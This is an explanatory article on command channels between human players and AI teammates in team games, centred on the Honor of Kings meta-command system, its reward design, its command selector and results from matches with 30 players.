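# Human-readable command channels between players and AI teammates

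## What a command channel is and how its value can be tested

In many team games, a person plays alongside software-controlled teammates, which researchers call agents. A command channel lets the person and an agent send each other explicit messages about what to do, separate from their actions in the game, using means such as map markers, menu entries, and typed or spoken orders. Suppose a player places an "attack here" marker on an enemy tower, and a distant agent turns and walks roughly toward it. The agent may be following the command, or it may have been heading that way anyway and will walk past the tower. The player has a second or two to decide whether to start the attack, and will probably lose if the agent doesn't join in.

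People can also be unsure whether their human teammates have understood them. In *Less Talk, More Trust*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) watched 22 people play League of Legends, a five-against-five battle game, and questioned them during the match. One player found it hard to judge from teammates' movements whether they had understood a signal, because some came closer and then turned around, while others signalled back but never came. But human strangers have learned the game by playing with other humans, and an agent often has not.

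### Why agents are hard to read

Developers often train game agents by self-play, in which an agent plays an enormous number of games with or against copies of itself and training strengthens whatever raised the score. If two copies that keep meeting in a narrow kitchen corridor both happen to step left in the early games, they stop colliding, the score goes up and training reinforces the habit. Stepping right would have worked just as well. The score doesn't favour the side a person would choose, because the agents never play with people during training. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, call such habits "brittle conventions" that transfer poorly to new partners.

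In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) noted that people did not immediately understand what agents in the mobile battle game Honor of Kings were trying to do, even though the agents could already outplay the top 1% of humans at fine control. The researchers' remedy was the meta-command, a message made of a location, an event and a time limit.

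The main alternative is to do without messages and train the agent to coordinate from what it observes its partners doing. Conveying intention through actions in this way is implicit communication; a message sent for the purpose is explicit communication. Sheng and Paleja pursued the implicit route in Overcooked-AI, a research version of a cooking game in which a team fills pots with onions and serves soup. They first train five teams of agents, with a bonus for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely within the next four steps, and another for playing unlike the other teams. A separate network then learns to estimate, from the last 20 steps of play, which of the five teams the play resembles. Write p(m) for the estimated probability of team m, and S(m) for that team's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The sum

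Q = Σ p(m) S(m)

rises when the play starts to look like that of a strong team. In training, the final agent earns a bonus whenever Q is higher ten steps later than it is now, so it learns to nudge its partners towards patterns that score well.

Thirty people tested the new agent, ten of them alone with an agent and twenty in pairs with an agent as third cook. Sheng and Paleja forbade talking, so the players had to infer everyone's intentions from their actions, though they could still use glances and other non-verbal cues. Each person or pair played in three kitchens, with the new agent and with two rivals trained with a wide variety of simulated partners. The new agent beat both rivals by a statistically significant margin in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. One person with the new agent averaged 251.4 points in a kitchen that requires a long chain of steps, against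 217.0 and 173.7 with the rivals. Two people with the new agent averaged 479.1 in a kitchen where the cooks depend on each other, against 435.1 and 423.0.

Each comparison had only ten teams, so finding no difference elsewhere is weak evidence that none exists. Players in the three-cook games also trusted the machine less than their human teammate. The study shows that teams can coordinate fairly well through actions alone, and anyone arguing for a command channel has to account for that. But no team had such a channel, so the scores can't show how much one would have helped.

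### What a message can carry

A message needs common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that both partners hold and know the other holds. "Attack here" works if both sides take "here" to mean the tower rather than the bush beside it, and each can count on the other to do so. Earlier work on messages between agents mostly ignored this. Gao and colleagues point out that those agents exchanged codes drawn from their internal representations, which people find hard to interpret. In *Unpacking Human-AI interactions*, Tsiakas and Murray-Rust (2024) call the wider problem a "semantic gap". Somebody has to translate a person's high-level decision into values and operations the model can handle, and the model's internal processes into something a person can follow. A designer can bridge part of the gap by fixing the messages in advance.

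The set of distinct messages a channel allows is its vocabulary. If a vocabulary has n messages and the sender is equally likely to use any of them, each message carries

log2(n) bits

of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question between equally likely options. League of Legends offers eight "smart" pings, quick alerts with fixed meanings such as Retreat, On My Way and Assist Me, which players pick from a wheel. Eight options make log2(8) = 3 bits. Doubling the wheel to sixteen would add only one more bit, and would give the player twice as many options to search in the middle of a fight.

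Such a wheel carries at most three bits per message, and it carries less when players use some pings much more than others, because a message the receiver could have guessed conveys little information. Lee and colleagues cite usage figures of 0.267 per minute for the most common ping, On My Way, and 0.164 for the next, Enemy Missing. The average information per message is −Σ p log2(p), where p is each message's share of use. If one ping made up half of all traffic and the other seven split the rest evenly, the wheel would carry about 2.4 bits per message. Adding a position to each ping raises the capacity. If the player can place each of the eight signals on any of 100 map squares, the channel has 800 distinct messages and a capacity of up to 9.6 bits per message, with no new symbols to learn.

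However, capacity is a poor guide to meaning. Expressiveness is how many different intentions a channel can convey, and how precisely. Legibility is how easily a person can tell from a message what the sender means and will do. An arbitrary eight-digit code has far more capacity than the wheel but almost no legibility. People also develop conventions, shared habits that let a small vocabulary convey more than its literal meanings. For example, League of Legends players sometimes reproach a teammate who has just played badly by placing Enemy Missing on top of them, a meaning a newcomer could not work out from the wheel.

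Message–action consistency is whether an agent does what its message says, or what it agreed to do. It can fail even when the agent acts in good faith. One player told Lee and colleagues that the game moves too fast to follow through on everything said in chat. Teammates did not make allowances for this, so the player avoided starting conversations.

### How people use short signals with each other

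*Why players use pings and annotations in Dota 2* (2017) combined an analysis of eight recorded matches with a survey of 167 experienced players, and identified six motives for using these tools. The players considered pings essential for winning, but not annotations, the marks they can draw on the map. This may be because pings are faster, even though a drawing can express more. *Understanding Player's Gesture Based Communicative Behavior in MOBA Games*, a study of pings in Heroes of the Storm, found that they had an immediate positive effect on team performance.

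Leavitt, Keegan and Clark's *Ping to Win?* (2016) found a concave relation between ping frequency and performance, so more pings are not always better. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that pings communicate quickly and precisely, but in large numbers they interrupt and distract. Players in their own study knew that teammates often miss, ignore or misread pings, so some stopped to type important messages even when doing so hurt their play. Votes on whether to contest an objective fared worse than pings. No such vote in the 22 matches drew more than three responses, partly because the situation had often changed before players could answer.

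Those are mostly observations of what players do when every tool is available. Vaddi, Toups and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Impact of Cooperative Communication Mechanics on Player Performance in Portal 2*, restricted the tools instead. Portal 2 is a puzzle game in which two players open linked doorways with a "portal gun". Twenty pairs each played four puzzle rooms, one with no channel, one with pings and gestures, one with voice and one with both. Pairs with voice, with or without pings, reached the first milestone faster than pairs with no channel. Pings and gestures alone did not differ significantly from any other condition. At the second milestone, the channel made no significant difference. Vaddi and colleagues suggest that the pairs had learned to coordinate by then, which is plausible, but only ten pairs had usable times for that milestone, and those were presumably the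 more capable ones.

In the condition without a channel, players had neither microphone nor pings, but they still communicated by firing their portal guns at things to point them out. The researchers could not distinguish these shots from ordinary ones, so we don't know how much these pairs communicated.

The best evidence here on what people choose to say when they can write anything comes from Pommerman, a two-against-two bombing game in which each player sees only part of the map. *Pow-Wow* (Yoneda, Walter and Naradowsky, 2020) collected 80 games by 59 people, who sent 2,513 free-text messages while playing against a strong search-based program. The humans won 15 games, tied 17 and lost 48. The researchers sorted the exchanges into 25 categories. Winning teams told each other what to do more often, while teams that tied spent more of the late game describing what they saw or were doing.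 This favours commands over commentary, although a team close to winning also has more occasion to give orders.

Yoneda and colleagues then gave two artificial teammates a simple version of what the humans had shared. Each agent received its partner's position, and the position of the target enemy whenever either agent saw it. Against a basic scripted opponent, these agents won 21 of 50 games, tied 22 and lost 7. Agents trained without the sharing won 8, tied 38 and lost 4. The extra wins replaced ties, and losses rose slightly. The software wrote the information directly into the partner's view of the map, so no agent had to interpret anything. The result therefore supports the value of sharing information but does not test legibility.

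### Three comparisons

A command channel can help because it delivers information, because a person can read it, or because it lets the person say something specific. An experiment has to separate these possible reasons.

Comparing a channel with no channel shows whether the channel is worth having, but not whether the benefit comes from its being human-readable. If the experimenter simply cuts the messages of an agent that learned to rely on them, the silent version is at an unfair disadvantage. A fairer baseline is an agent built to work without messages, like the one Sheng and Paleja trained. A practical problem, seen in the Portal 2 study, is that people who lose one channel improvise another.

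To isolate legibility, the experimenter has to keep the agent and its information fixed and change only the form of the message. For example, an agent might announce one of eight intentions. Half the participants see plain words ("defending the bridge") and half see one of eight abstract shapes, always the same shape for the same intention. Both vocabularies have the same capacity, so a difference in results comes from how easily people read them. The gap should shrink as people learn the shapes, so the result depends on how much practice they have had. In practice, the agent with unreadable messages is often a different agent, trained by emergent communication, in which agents develop their own message system because it helps them score. Such a comparison mixes legibility with skill. Readable messages can also be misunderstood. In the card game Hanabi, a hint in plain terms can carry a second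 meaning that only one partner knows.

Testing a small vocabulary against an open one can show what people lose when designers keep the messages simple. But a menu and a microphone differ in more than vocabulary. Speech leaves the hands free, takes time, and can be misrecognized when the listener is a machine. The Portal 2 study of pings and voice made a comparison of this kind between humans. It found no significant difference in speed, which with 20 pairs is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

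### What to measure, and why the measures disagree

Researchers usually test a command channel's value by measuring score or win rate. Another measure is response rate, the share of a sender's commands that a teammate acts on. Researchers also ask people which version they prefer or trust, and how hard they had to work. Many measure this workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with items on mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, success and frustration.

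A high response rate can go with a low score, because an obedient agent also carries out bad orders. Gao and colleagues warn that an agent that picks human commands at random can be a disaster for the team. Response rates can also overstate how responsive an agent is. The teammate in the opening example counts as responsive even if it was walking to the tower anyway, so the rate needs to be compared with how often the agent does the same thing when nobody asks.

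Players' preferences can depend on more than how well a channel performs. The Portal 2 players preferred voice, although it was not significantly faster than pings. In League of Legends, Lee and colleagues found that players were wary of talkative teammates, even friendly ones, because they expected them to turn abusive once the match went badly. One player agreed that pings were vital but still muted a teammate who sent a barrage of them. Results from human teams cannot show whether players would also be wary of an agent that never insults anyone.

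A team can win more games with a command channel while its members find the work more tiring, because every message takes time and attention from both sender and receiver. Vaddi and colleagues call this communication overhead. Win rate also depends on how good the agent is by itself. If the agent is strong enough to win with any team, adding a channel will barely raise the win rate, even if human teammates find the agent much easier to work with. In such games, response rates and questionnaires are more sensitive measures.

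## Honor of Kings: how the shared command system works

Honor of Kings is a mobile game in which two teams of five fight across a symmetrical map, and a team wins by destroying the crystal in the enemy's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Players need skill in both micro-operation, which means aiming, dodging and combining a hero's abilities from second to second, and macro-strategy, which means deciding where to go next, what to fight for and who should come along. Tencent, which makes the game, already had an agent called WuKong that in 2020 won 95.2% of 42 matches against professionals and 97.7% of 642,047 matches against top-ranked players, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025).

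WuKong's macro-strategy was quite unlike a person's, and it could not discuss plans with human teammates. Human players share their plans by dragging a signal button onto the small map in the corner of the screen, which makes a yellow circle appear at that spot on their teammates' maps. Gao and colleagues connected their agents to this system so that players and agents could send signals to each other. They note that in much of the earlier research on people and robots, the person gives orders and the robot only receives them.

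### From a map signal to a command and back

The system converts people's signals and agents' plans into meta-commands, written ⟨L, E, T⟩ for location, event and time limit. The location is a square in a 12-by-12 grid over the map. The event is one of the game's 103 units, which include heroes, towers, monsters and minions (small computer-controlled soldiers). The event names only a target, so "dragon" has to stand for "kill the dragon".

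Every command has a 20-second time limit, so "come and kill the dragon" expires after 20 seconds even if the dragon is still alive. The researchers chose this limit because they timed expert players and found that they finished about 80% of such plans within 20 seconds.

When a player drags an attack signal onto the dragon, the game engine turns the gesture into a structured record, and a hand-written function extracts the location and the event. Every agent on the team then receives the result, ⟨the dragon's square, dragon, 20 seconds⟩. This step uses no machine learning, so it avoids speech recognition errors, although the player can still drag the signal to the wrong square on a phone screen.

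An agent's command goes through the same function in reverse and appears on the players' maps as an ordinary signal. In matches with people, Gao and colleagues let only one agent signal every 20 seconds, because people on human teams tend to signal one at a time. The software picks a human teammate at random, estimates how much each agent's current plan would be worth to that person, and has the agent with the most valuable plan send it. The signal is therefore closer to a suggestion ("this is where you'd be most useful") than to a status report. If there are several people on the team, they all see the signal, even though the software estimated its value for only one of them.

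### Where an agent's own plans come from

A neural network called the command encoder supplies each agent with its own plans to offer. It takes in a hero's view of the match, including positions, health and gold, and outputs a probability for each location and each event.

Du, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Diverse Policies in MOBA Games via Macro-Goals*, had built a similar network to make agents' strategies more varied. Agents like WuKong played much the same strategy in every match, which made them easier to counter. The researchers divided a player's intentions into "where to go" and "what to do", and trained the network on top players' matches to predict both about 30 seconds ahead. They drew different predictions each time, so the agents varied their plans even with the same five heroes. The command system puts plans of this kind on the players' maps, whereas these earlier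 agents did not show theirs to anyone.

Gao and colleagues trained the encoder on replays of matches by the top 1% of players. They picked random moments in a replay and checked where a hero was 20 seconds later and which unit it was engaging. The encoder was trained to predict that location and unit from the earlier moment. So if a hero was fighting the dragon 20 seconds later, the encoder learned that an expert in the earlier situation would go and kill the dragon.

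Heroes spend far more time in some squares than in others, so an encoder could do fairly well by always predicting the most visited ones. To discourage this, the researchers used focal loss, a training formula that gives less weight to examples the network already gets right. If the network assigns probability p to the correct answer, focal loss multiplies the usual penalty, −log(p), by (1 − p)². The multiplier is 0.01 when p is 0.9 and 0.81 when p is 0.1, so training concentrates on the plans the network still gets wrong.

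They then compared the encoder's commands with those of strong players, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p log(p/q),

which is zero when two distributions p and q are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence was 4.96 before training and 0.44 after it. The trained encoder sends heroes to roughly the places where strong players go, in roughly the right proportions.

This measure checks proportions but not timing, so an encoder that called for the dragon as often as experts do, but always just after it had died, would still score well. The training examples also record what experts did, not what they signalled. People signal only some of their plans, probably those they want help with, and hardly anyone needs to announce that they are about to clear minions in their own lane. The encoder has learned to predict movements, but its data doesn't show which of them a teammate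 would want to hear about. Another network, the selector, has to compensate for this.

### Choosing which command to follow

After the player's dragon signal arrives, one agent's encoder might propose clearing the minions in the top lane, while another's proposes defending a tower. Each agent then has its own plan, the player's, and possibly other agents' plans. The selector estimates the value of each plan and picks one, so a player's command has no special authority. The agent follows that plan until the next round of communication, 20 seconds later.

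For each 20-second window, the selector's training adds up the ordinary game rewards r in two parts:

R = (sum of r before reaching L) + β × (sum of r from then until T)

The rewards include 1 for killing an enemy hero, −1 for dying, small amounts for gold and 2.5 for destroying the enemy's base. The weight β, which Gao and colleagues set to 2, makes what happens after arrival count double. Their reasoning is that there is no point in walking to the dragon if nobody can kill it in time. The selector then tries to maximize

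G = expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the return from the current window, R₁ the return from the next, and so on, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later windows count for less.

Some invented numbers show what β does. Suppose an agent that follows the dragon signal would collect 0.2 in rewards on the way and 1.5 after arriving, while clearing minions would bring 1.0 and 0.8 over the same two periods. Without the extra weight, clearing minions scores higher, 1.8 to 1.7. With β = 2, which doubles the rewards from the second period, following the signal scores higher, 3.2 to 2.6. If the hero would need the full 20 seconds to get there, following the signal earns nothing in the second period and will probably score lower. Two agents can therefore respond differently to the same signal, which is sensible because a distant hero would arrive too late to help.

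The second sum, however, counts any reward the agent earns after reaching the square, whether or not it comes from the dragon. Killing an enemy hero who happens to be hiding nearby raises the value of "come and kill the dragon" just as killing the dragon does. The selector therefore learns how rewarding it is to be at a place, regardless of whether the agent carries out the event.

The researchers trained the selector by self-play, without human players. Every 20 seconds, each agent sent its encoder's most probable command to its teammates with probability 0.8, and each agent chose among the commands it had received. The selector reads each command as a small image of the 12-by-12 map, which helps it give similar values to neighbouring squares. Otherwise, an agent that values the dragon's square but not the one beside it will ignore a player who marks the wrong square by mistake. Removing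 the part of the network that reads commands this way, along with a linked part that combines them with the state of the match, lowered the response rate by 20%.

In matches between teams made up only of agents, the selector clearly earned its place. Each version of the agent played 600 matches against WuKong:

| How each agent chose a command | Win rate against WuKong |
|---|---|
| Always its own, with no messages | 49.2% |
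| One at random | 18.5% |
| The nearest one | 39.5% |
| The one the selector valued most | 57.8% |

The first row is a fair baseline because the underlying agent had learned to play by following its own commands and played no worse when the messages stopped. The 8.6-point gap between the first and last rows is too large to attribute to chance in 600 matches. Messages that carry little more than a map square can therefore help a team, at least when every member has the same training. But an agent that accepted commands without judging them did far worse than one that received no messages. These matches do not show whether people could read the messages; Gao and colleagues tested the system separately with 30 players.

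### Carrying it out

Once an agent has selected the dragon signal, the action network takes over and chooses its movements and attacks. The researchers built this network by giving WuKong further training with a command as an extra input. The agent kept its usual rewards for gold, kills and so on. It also received an intrinsic reward, one the designers add to shape behaviour and which does not come from the game itself. At each step this reward is

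r_int = (distance to L before the step) − (distance to L after the step).

If the hero starts six squares from the dragon and moves one square closer, it earns 1. If it backs away by a square to avoid an attack, it loses 1. Over the whole trip the steps cancel out and leave

starting distance − final distance,

apart from a small discount for later steps. An agent that walks back and forth earns nothing extra, and a detour costs it little as long as it arrives. After it arrives, staying put earns zero and leaving costs points.

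The full training objective is

expected value of (ordinary rewards + α × intrinsic rewards),

with discounting on both parts and the intrinsic part running only for the 20 seconds of the command. The weight α sets how strongly the agent sticks to a destination once it has one.

The intrinsic reward brings the hero to the dragon's square and keeps it there, but it doesn't make the hero attack the dragon. That depends on the ordinary rewards, which should usually favour attacking because they include points for attacking monsters and for the temporary bonus a team gains from killing a large one. If two enemy heroes are waiting in the square, the same rewards may favour fighting them first or running away.

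### How much of the command binds the agent

With 144 locations and 103 events, there are 14,832 possible commands. The capacity is

log2(144 × 103) ≈ 13.9 bits

per command, or per 20 seconds. That is well above the 3 bits of the League of Legends ping wheel. The time limit adds nothing, because it never varies.

But the agent does not use all of this. When it selects a human's command, the system replaces the human's event E with E*, which stands for whatever the action network judges best at that location. The lists of inputs to the networks confirm this. The action network receives the command as one marked square out of 144, and the selector receives up to five such maps. Neither gets the event at all. Only the location binds the agent, and it carries

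log2(144) ≈ 7.2 bits.

The other 6.7 bits drop out between the player's thumb and the agent's decision.

In practice the loss is smaller than 6.7 bits, because location and event are usually correlated. If the dragon is the only thing worth fighting in its square, the agent can infer what the player wants from the location alone. The event matters in crowded squares. Suppose a square holds an enemy tower, a wave of minions, a wounded enemy hero and a monster, and the player is equally likely to mean any of them. Naming the target would then add 2 bits. Teammates also most need to agree on a target in these squares.

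Gao and colleagues dropped the event because training the agent to carry out events would require a separate reward for each one. They argue that with so many possible strategies, this would generalize poorly or be impossible. They also compare the agent to a person, who likewise goes to the place and then does what seems best. Many good teammates do behave this way. A player who answers a call to the dragon and walks into an ambush should deal with the ambush, and doing so doesn't mean they ignored the signal.

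The earlier system of Du and colleagues suggests that the designers could have kept some of the event. Its reward had the same form, but it measured distance to a goal that included resources such as towers, monsters and each hero's share of gold, so agents earned points for moving closer to "what to do" as well as to "where to go". Those goals were coarser than a choice among 103 units, and no human had to read them. Still, a reward for a few broad purposes looks feasible, even if one for every unit does not.

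The channel shows players where to go but is vague about what to do there. When an agent's signal appears on the dragon, anybody who knows the game can see where the agent is calling teammates. The encoder may have predicted "dragon" as the event, but the action network does not receive that prediction, so nothing ties the hero to that event once it arrives. Message–action consistency therefore depends on whether the agent's choice of action in that square matches what the player expects. It will match when the best action is obvious. But a player who wants something unusual, such as leaving the dragon alive and hiding beside it to ambush the enemy team, cannot communicate that. The agent would come to the right square but might well attack the dragon.

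The vocabulary also has no message for "yes" or "no". A player who marks the enemy tower has to watch which way the agent turns, much as they would without a channel. If the agent doesn't come, the player can't tell whether the selector chose another plan or the agent set out and gave up. An agent could accept by signalling the same square back, but only one agent may signal every 20 seconds, and the software chooses that signal by value, not as a reply. One extra bit for "coming" or "not coming" might improve legibility more than keeping the 6.7 bits the system discards.

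### The price of obedience

Raising α made the action network complete more of its commands, and the rate could get close to 100%. An agent that reliable would be easier to work with, but as α increased, the win rate against the original WuKong rose at first and then dropped quickly. An agent that prioritizes reaching its square over almost everything else will keep walking when the plan has gone bad, and may die on the way.

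The early rise suggests that some commitment helps the agent's own play, perhaps because the destinations came from an encoder trained on experts. Gao and colleagues chose α = 16, and with this setting the agent completed 82% of its commands and won close to half its matches against the best existing agents. Since the action network receives only the location, "completed" presumably means that the agent reached the right square in time, so the figure is probably weak evidence of whether it did what the command's event required.

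The researchers point out that 82% is close to the human rate of 80%, but the human rate depends on the time limit they chose. Experts finish about 80% of their plans within 20 seconds, and the figure would have been higher with a limit of 30. Matching the human rate is a reasonable target for an agent that should feel like a human teammate, but it does not show that 82% is reliable enough for a player who is about to start a fight.

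The commands in these tests came from the agent's own encoder, which proposes what an expert might do in that hero's situation. People's commands can be worse. For example, a player may call a badly injured hero to the dragon without checking its health. Obeying people at any given α therefore probably hurts performance more than these tests suggest, and the selector exists partly to reject such commands.

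From the player's side, the selector and the action network multiply each other's failures. If the selector accepted three-quarters of a player's signals and the action network completed 82% of those, the agent would follow through on

0.75 × 0.82 ≈ 0.62

of them, or about five in eight. Raising α improves only the second factor. A designer who wanted a more obedient teammate could also make the selector favour human commands, at the risk of moving towards the agents that picked commands at random and won 18.5% of their matches.

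The same trade-off appeared when the researchers tried to make agents helpful without any commands. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) first rewarded agents directly whenever a simulated human teammate did well on things players care about, such as taking part in kills. The agents learned to follow that teammate for the whole match. The teammate's personal statistics improved, but the team's win rate fell so far that the researchers did not try this version with people. The agents had been rewarded for successes the teammate would have had without their help.

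The remedy was to estimate how well the teammate would do beside an ordinary agent, and to reward the new agent only for improving on that estimate. Strong players won 46.7% of their matches with this version and 52% with WuKong, but they generally rated it a better teammate than WuKong. With 15 strong players and 20 matches each, the gap of about five points could easily be chance. The same participants had named a high personal score as a goal more often than winning the match. So the α that wins the most matches may not be the one people would choose, and some players might give up a few wins for a teammate that reliably comes when called.

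### A vocabulary for one kind of game

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that meta-commands suit multiplayer battle arenas like Honor of Kings and cannot be carried over directly to first-person shooters or massively multiplayer online games. The format relies on a fixed map that all players know from above, where a square is usually enough to identify a purpose. A square on a shooter's map might contain three floors of a building, and "take cover" depends on where the enemy is standing. Gao and colleagues hoped to move to a more general format, such as natural language, and to add voice and typed text to the signals. Developers have since moved in that direction. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *F.A.C.U.L*, let players speak their orders in a shooter, and Tencent Cloud describes a mode of Honor of Kings in which players command AI teammates by voice.

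Judging by where the training effort went, a richer vocabulary would not be enough by itself. The encoder, which produces commands like a strong player's, took 26 hours to train on 8 graphics processors, or 208 processor-hours. The action network took 48 hours on 560 faster processors and the selector 24 hours on 680, together about 43,000 processor-hours, not counting the training of WuKong. Most of this computation went into teaching the agents which commands to follow and how to follow them without losing the match. Agents that take orders in full sentences would have to learn that too.

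## Honor of Kings: what happened when people played with it

In matches between teams of agents, the selector raised the win rate against WuKong to 57.8%, from 49.2% for agents that followed their own plans without communicating. Gao and colleagues also had the different kinds of agent play each other, in 600 matches per pairing, and teams with the trained selector again did about ten points better than those that didn't communicate. Letting only one agent at a time send a command, which is closer to how people signal, made little difference.

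The agents had learned to use commands by playing with copies of themselves. People send different commands than those copies do, and at different times. They may also ignore the commands the agents send them, so the researchers tested the system with 30 experienced players.

### Three kinds of teammate

The game's operator recruited 15 high-level players (top 1%) and 15 general players (top 30%), all of whom had played for more than three years. Each person played with every kind of agent (a within-participant design), so differences in skill between people could not explain differences between the agents.

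People played with three kinds of AI teammate. The silent agents followed only their own plans, sent no signals and ignored the player's. The random agents picked at random from the available commands, including their own plans and the player's signals. The trained agents used the selector. The agents on a team could not message each other, so any benefit had to come from messages to or from people. The opponents were always five silent agents.

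Each person played 20 matches as the only human on the team. The high-level players also played 10 matches in teams with two humans and 10 in teams with three. Gao and colleagues increased the agents' total reaction time from 193 to 320 milliseconds to bring their abilities closer to those of strong human players. Participants rated their teammates after every match. They earned $5 per match and another $2 if they won.

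The researchers did not tell players which kind of agent they had, but wrote in the instructions that agent teammates would send signals. The silent agents never sent any, so an attentive player could have recognized them within a few minutes, and may have marked them down for not sending the promised signals. The random and trained agents both sent signals, so players could tell those two apart only by how they behaved.

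### Who won

The last two columns give differences in percentage points.

| Team | Silent | Random | Trained | Random minus silent | Trained minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 general player, 4 agents | 23% | 5% | 37% | −18 | +32 |
| 1 high-level player, 4 agents | 42% | 28% | 54% | −14 | +26 |
| 2 high-level players, 3 agents | 26% | 18% | 39% | −8 | +21 |
| 3 high-level players, 2 agents | 8% | 3% | 18% | −5 | +15 |

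A team of five silent agents would win about half its matches against five identical agents. Replacing one agent with a high-level player lowered the win rate to 42%, and replacing one with a general player lowered it to 23%. The people were the weakest members of these teams, which is why win rates fell with all three kinds of agent as the number of people rose. With trained agents, a team with one high-level player won 54% of its matches, so the commands at least offset the loss from including a person. With one general player, they offset about half of the loss.

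The trained agents beat the silent ones by 10 to 14 points in all four kinds of team. The gain was no larger in agent-only matches than in matches with humans, so the selector's training carried over to human partners it had not trained with. The readable format probably helped, because the agents had to use map signals players already knew instead of inventing a code. The encoder had also learned its plans from human matches.

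### The channel without the selector

Readable commands helped only when the agents were good at deciding which ones to follow. The random agents used the same map signals as the trained agents, and players could read both equally well, but teams with random agents won less often than teams with silent agents in every comparison.

Random choice damages a team in at least two ways. An agent may abandon a sound plan to obey a poor order, or pass up a good order. Its signals also become unreliable. If a random agent signals that the dragon is worth attacking and the player then marks a tower, the agent may pick either one. The player knows what the agent's signal means but has little idea whether the agent will act on it, so readable signals can still leave an agent's behaviour hard to predict. Gao and colleagues do not report how often any of the agents followed their own signals.

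The "random minus silent" column does not isolate the effect of a channel, because it also includes the effect of choosing commands at random. No designer would ship an agent that does that. In the agent-only matches, agents that took the nearest command won about twice as often as agents that chose at random, though still less often than silent agents. The researchers did not test the nearest-command rule with people.

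The "trained minus random" column also doesn't measure the effect of the selector without a channel. In the human test, the selector could choose only between an agent's own plan and the players' signals. Without signals, only the agent's plan would have remained, and the agent would have behaved like a silent one. The results therefore support the combination of a channel and a trained selector, but they don't show how much each contributed.

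The test also switched on both directions of the channel together. The trained agents responded to the player's signals and showed the player their own suggestions, and either could have produced the extra wins. Testing an agent that displays its plans but ignores the player's signals would have helped to separate the two effects. If players had also won more often with that agent than with the silent one, that gain would have come from people reading the agent's plans.

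Gao and colleagues compared playing Honor of Kings with a command channel and without one, and their result shows that a small, readable vocabulary can be useful. They didn't compare the channel with unreadable messages or free language, and Wei and colleagues took up spoken orders only later, in a different game. So we can't tell from this result how much of the benefit depends on the messages being readable, or what players would gain from a larger vocabulary.

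### Who followed whose commands

The trained agents accepted 73.05% of commands from high-level players and 61.17% of those from general players. High-level players accepted 78.50% of the agents' commands, and general players accepted 73.43%.

The selector is meant to reject bad commands, so the lower response rate for general players is desirable if less skilled players give more of them. The agents turned down nearly two in five of the general players' commands. In earlier tests, the action network completed 82% of commands. If a "response" means that the selector chose the command, and if the 82% also applies to people's commands, an agent would have reached the requested square in time for about 60% of high-level players' commands and 50% of general players' commands.

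High-level players responded to 74.91% of each other's commands, almost the same as the agents' 73.05%. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the selector's values are close to those of strong players. But similar rates don't mean that the agents and players would accept the same commands. With these rates, they could have disagreed on as many as 52% of all commands, though they probably disagreed on far fewer. In one example from a match, with three commands on the map, the selector's choices for five heroes were consistent with how high-level players ranked the commands, but a single example can't establish how often this happens.

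The reported response rate of general players to each other is 72.34%. This figure must come from somewhere other than the matches described, because general players never shared a team in them.

A more serious gap is the missing response rate for the silent agents. Those agents ignored every signal, but their own plans would sometimes have taken them to the marked square anyway. This should happen fairly often with high-level players, because the encoder learned to predict where such players go. Without that baseline, it is impossible to tell how much of the 73.05% was coincidence.

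People were far less willing to follow the random agents, with general players following 41.07% of their commands and high-level players 35.69%. So players did not simply obey whatever appeared on the map. The random agents' suggestions may have been worse, since the published procedure for choosing the most valuable signal relies on the trained selector. Players may also have stopped listening to teammates who seemed unreliable. Better suggestions would fix the first problem, but fixing the second would also require agents to behave consistently.

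### How players rated their teammates

Players answered each question on a scale from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). These are the mean scores:

| Question | Players | Silent | Random | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agents respond reasonably to your commands? | General | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| | High-level | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Were the agents' own commands reasonable? | General | – | 1.9 | 4.3 |
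| | High-level | – | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| Overall preference | General | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| | High-level | 2.5 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

On the questionnaire's first question, a score of 1 meant "No response, or totally unreasonable" and 2 meant little response or a mostly unreasonable one. An agent that ignores every command should score 1, but the silent agents averaged 2.3 and 2.2. Players apparently mistook some of the agents' ordinary movements for responses. The same problem affects the response rates, as with the distant agent that turns towards a marked tower for unrelated reasons.

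Players rated the random agents slightly above the silent ones for responsiveness but far below them overall. Gao and colleagues conclude that collaboration matters to players, though less than winning. The win rates are consistent with this, since a general player won 5% of matches with random agents and 23% with silent ones. But participants were told to win as often as possible and were paid extra for winning. People playing for fun might be more forgiving of a teammate that tries to follow orders but does it badly.

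It is beyond reasonable doubt that players disliked the random agents overall, but only likely that they found them slightly more responsive. If each player counts as one observation, which is a cautious way to treat repeated ratings by the same person, the published variances imply that the responsiveness gap is about twice its standard error for general players and one and a half times for high-level players. The gaps in overall preference are more than six times their standard errors.

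Players rated the trained agents highly on every question. General players rated the agents' responses 4.0 even though the agents refused 39% of their commands. An agent can evidently refuse fairly often without annoying people, at least if its refusals make sense or go unnoticed during a fight.

### How firm the numbers are

Gao and colleagues do not report margins of error for the win rates or how many matches each rate is based on. Each person's 20 matches were probably divided among the three kinds of agent, which would give about 100 matches per kind at each skill level.

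On that assumption, the trained agents' advantage over the silent ones was 14 points with general players (95% interval about 1 to 27) and 12 points with high-level players (about −2 to 26). Pooling the two groups gives 13 points (about 4 to 22). The channel and selector together very probably helped, but the benefit could be modest or very large. The calculation treats matches as independent, which isn't quite right because each person played many of them.

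The figures for larger teams are harder to interpret. If the 15 high-level players each played ten matches in groups of three, and the matches were split evenly among three kinds of agent, there would be about 17 matches per kind. A 3% win rate would then be about half a win, so the researchers must have organized or counted these matches differently.

Gao and colleagues calculated the 95% intervals for the preference scores over games rather than people. One person's 20 ratings are not independent of each other, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

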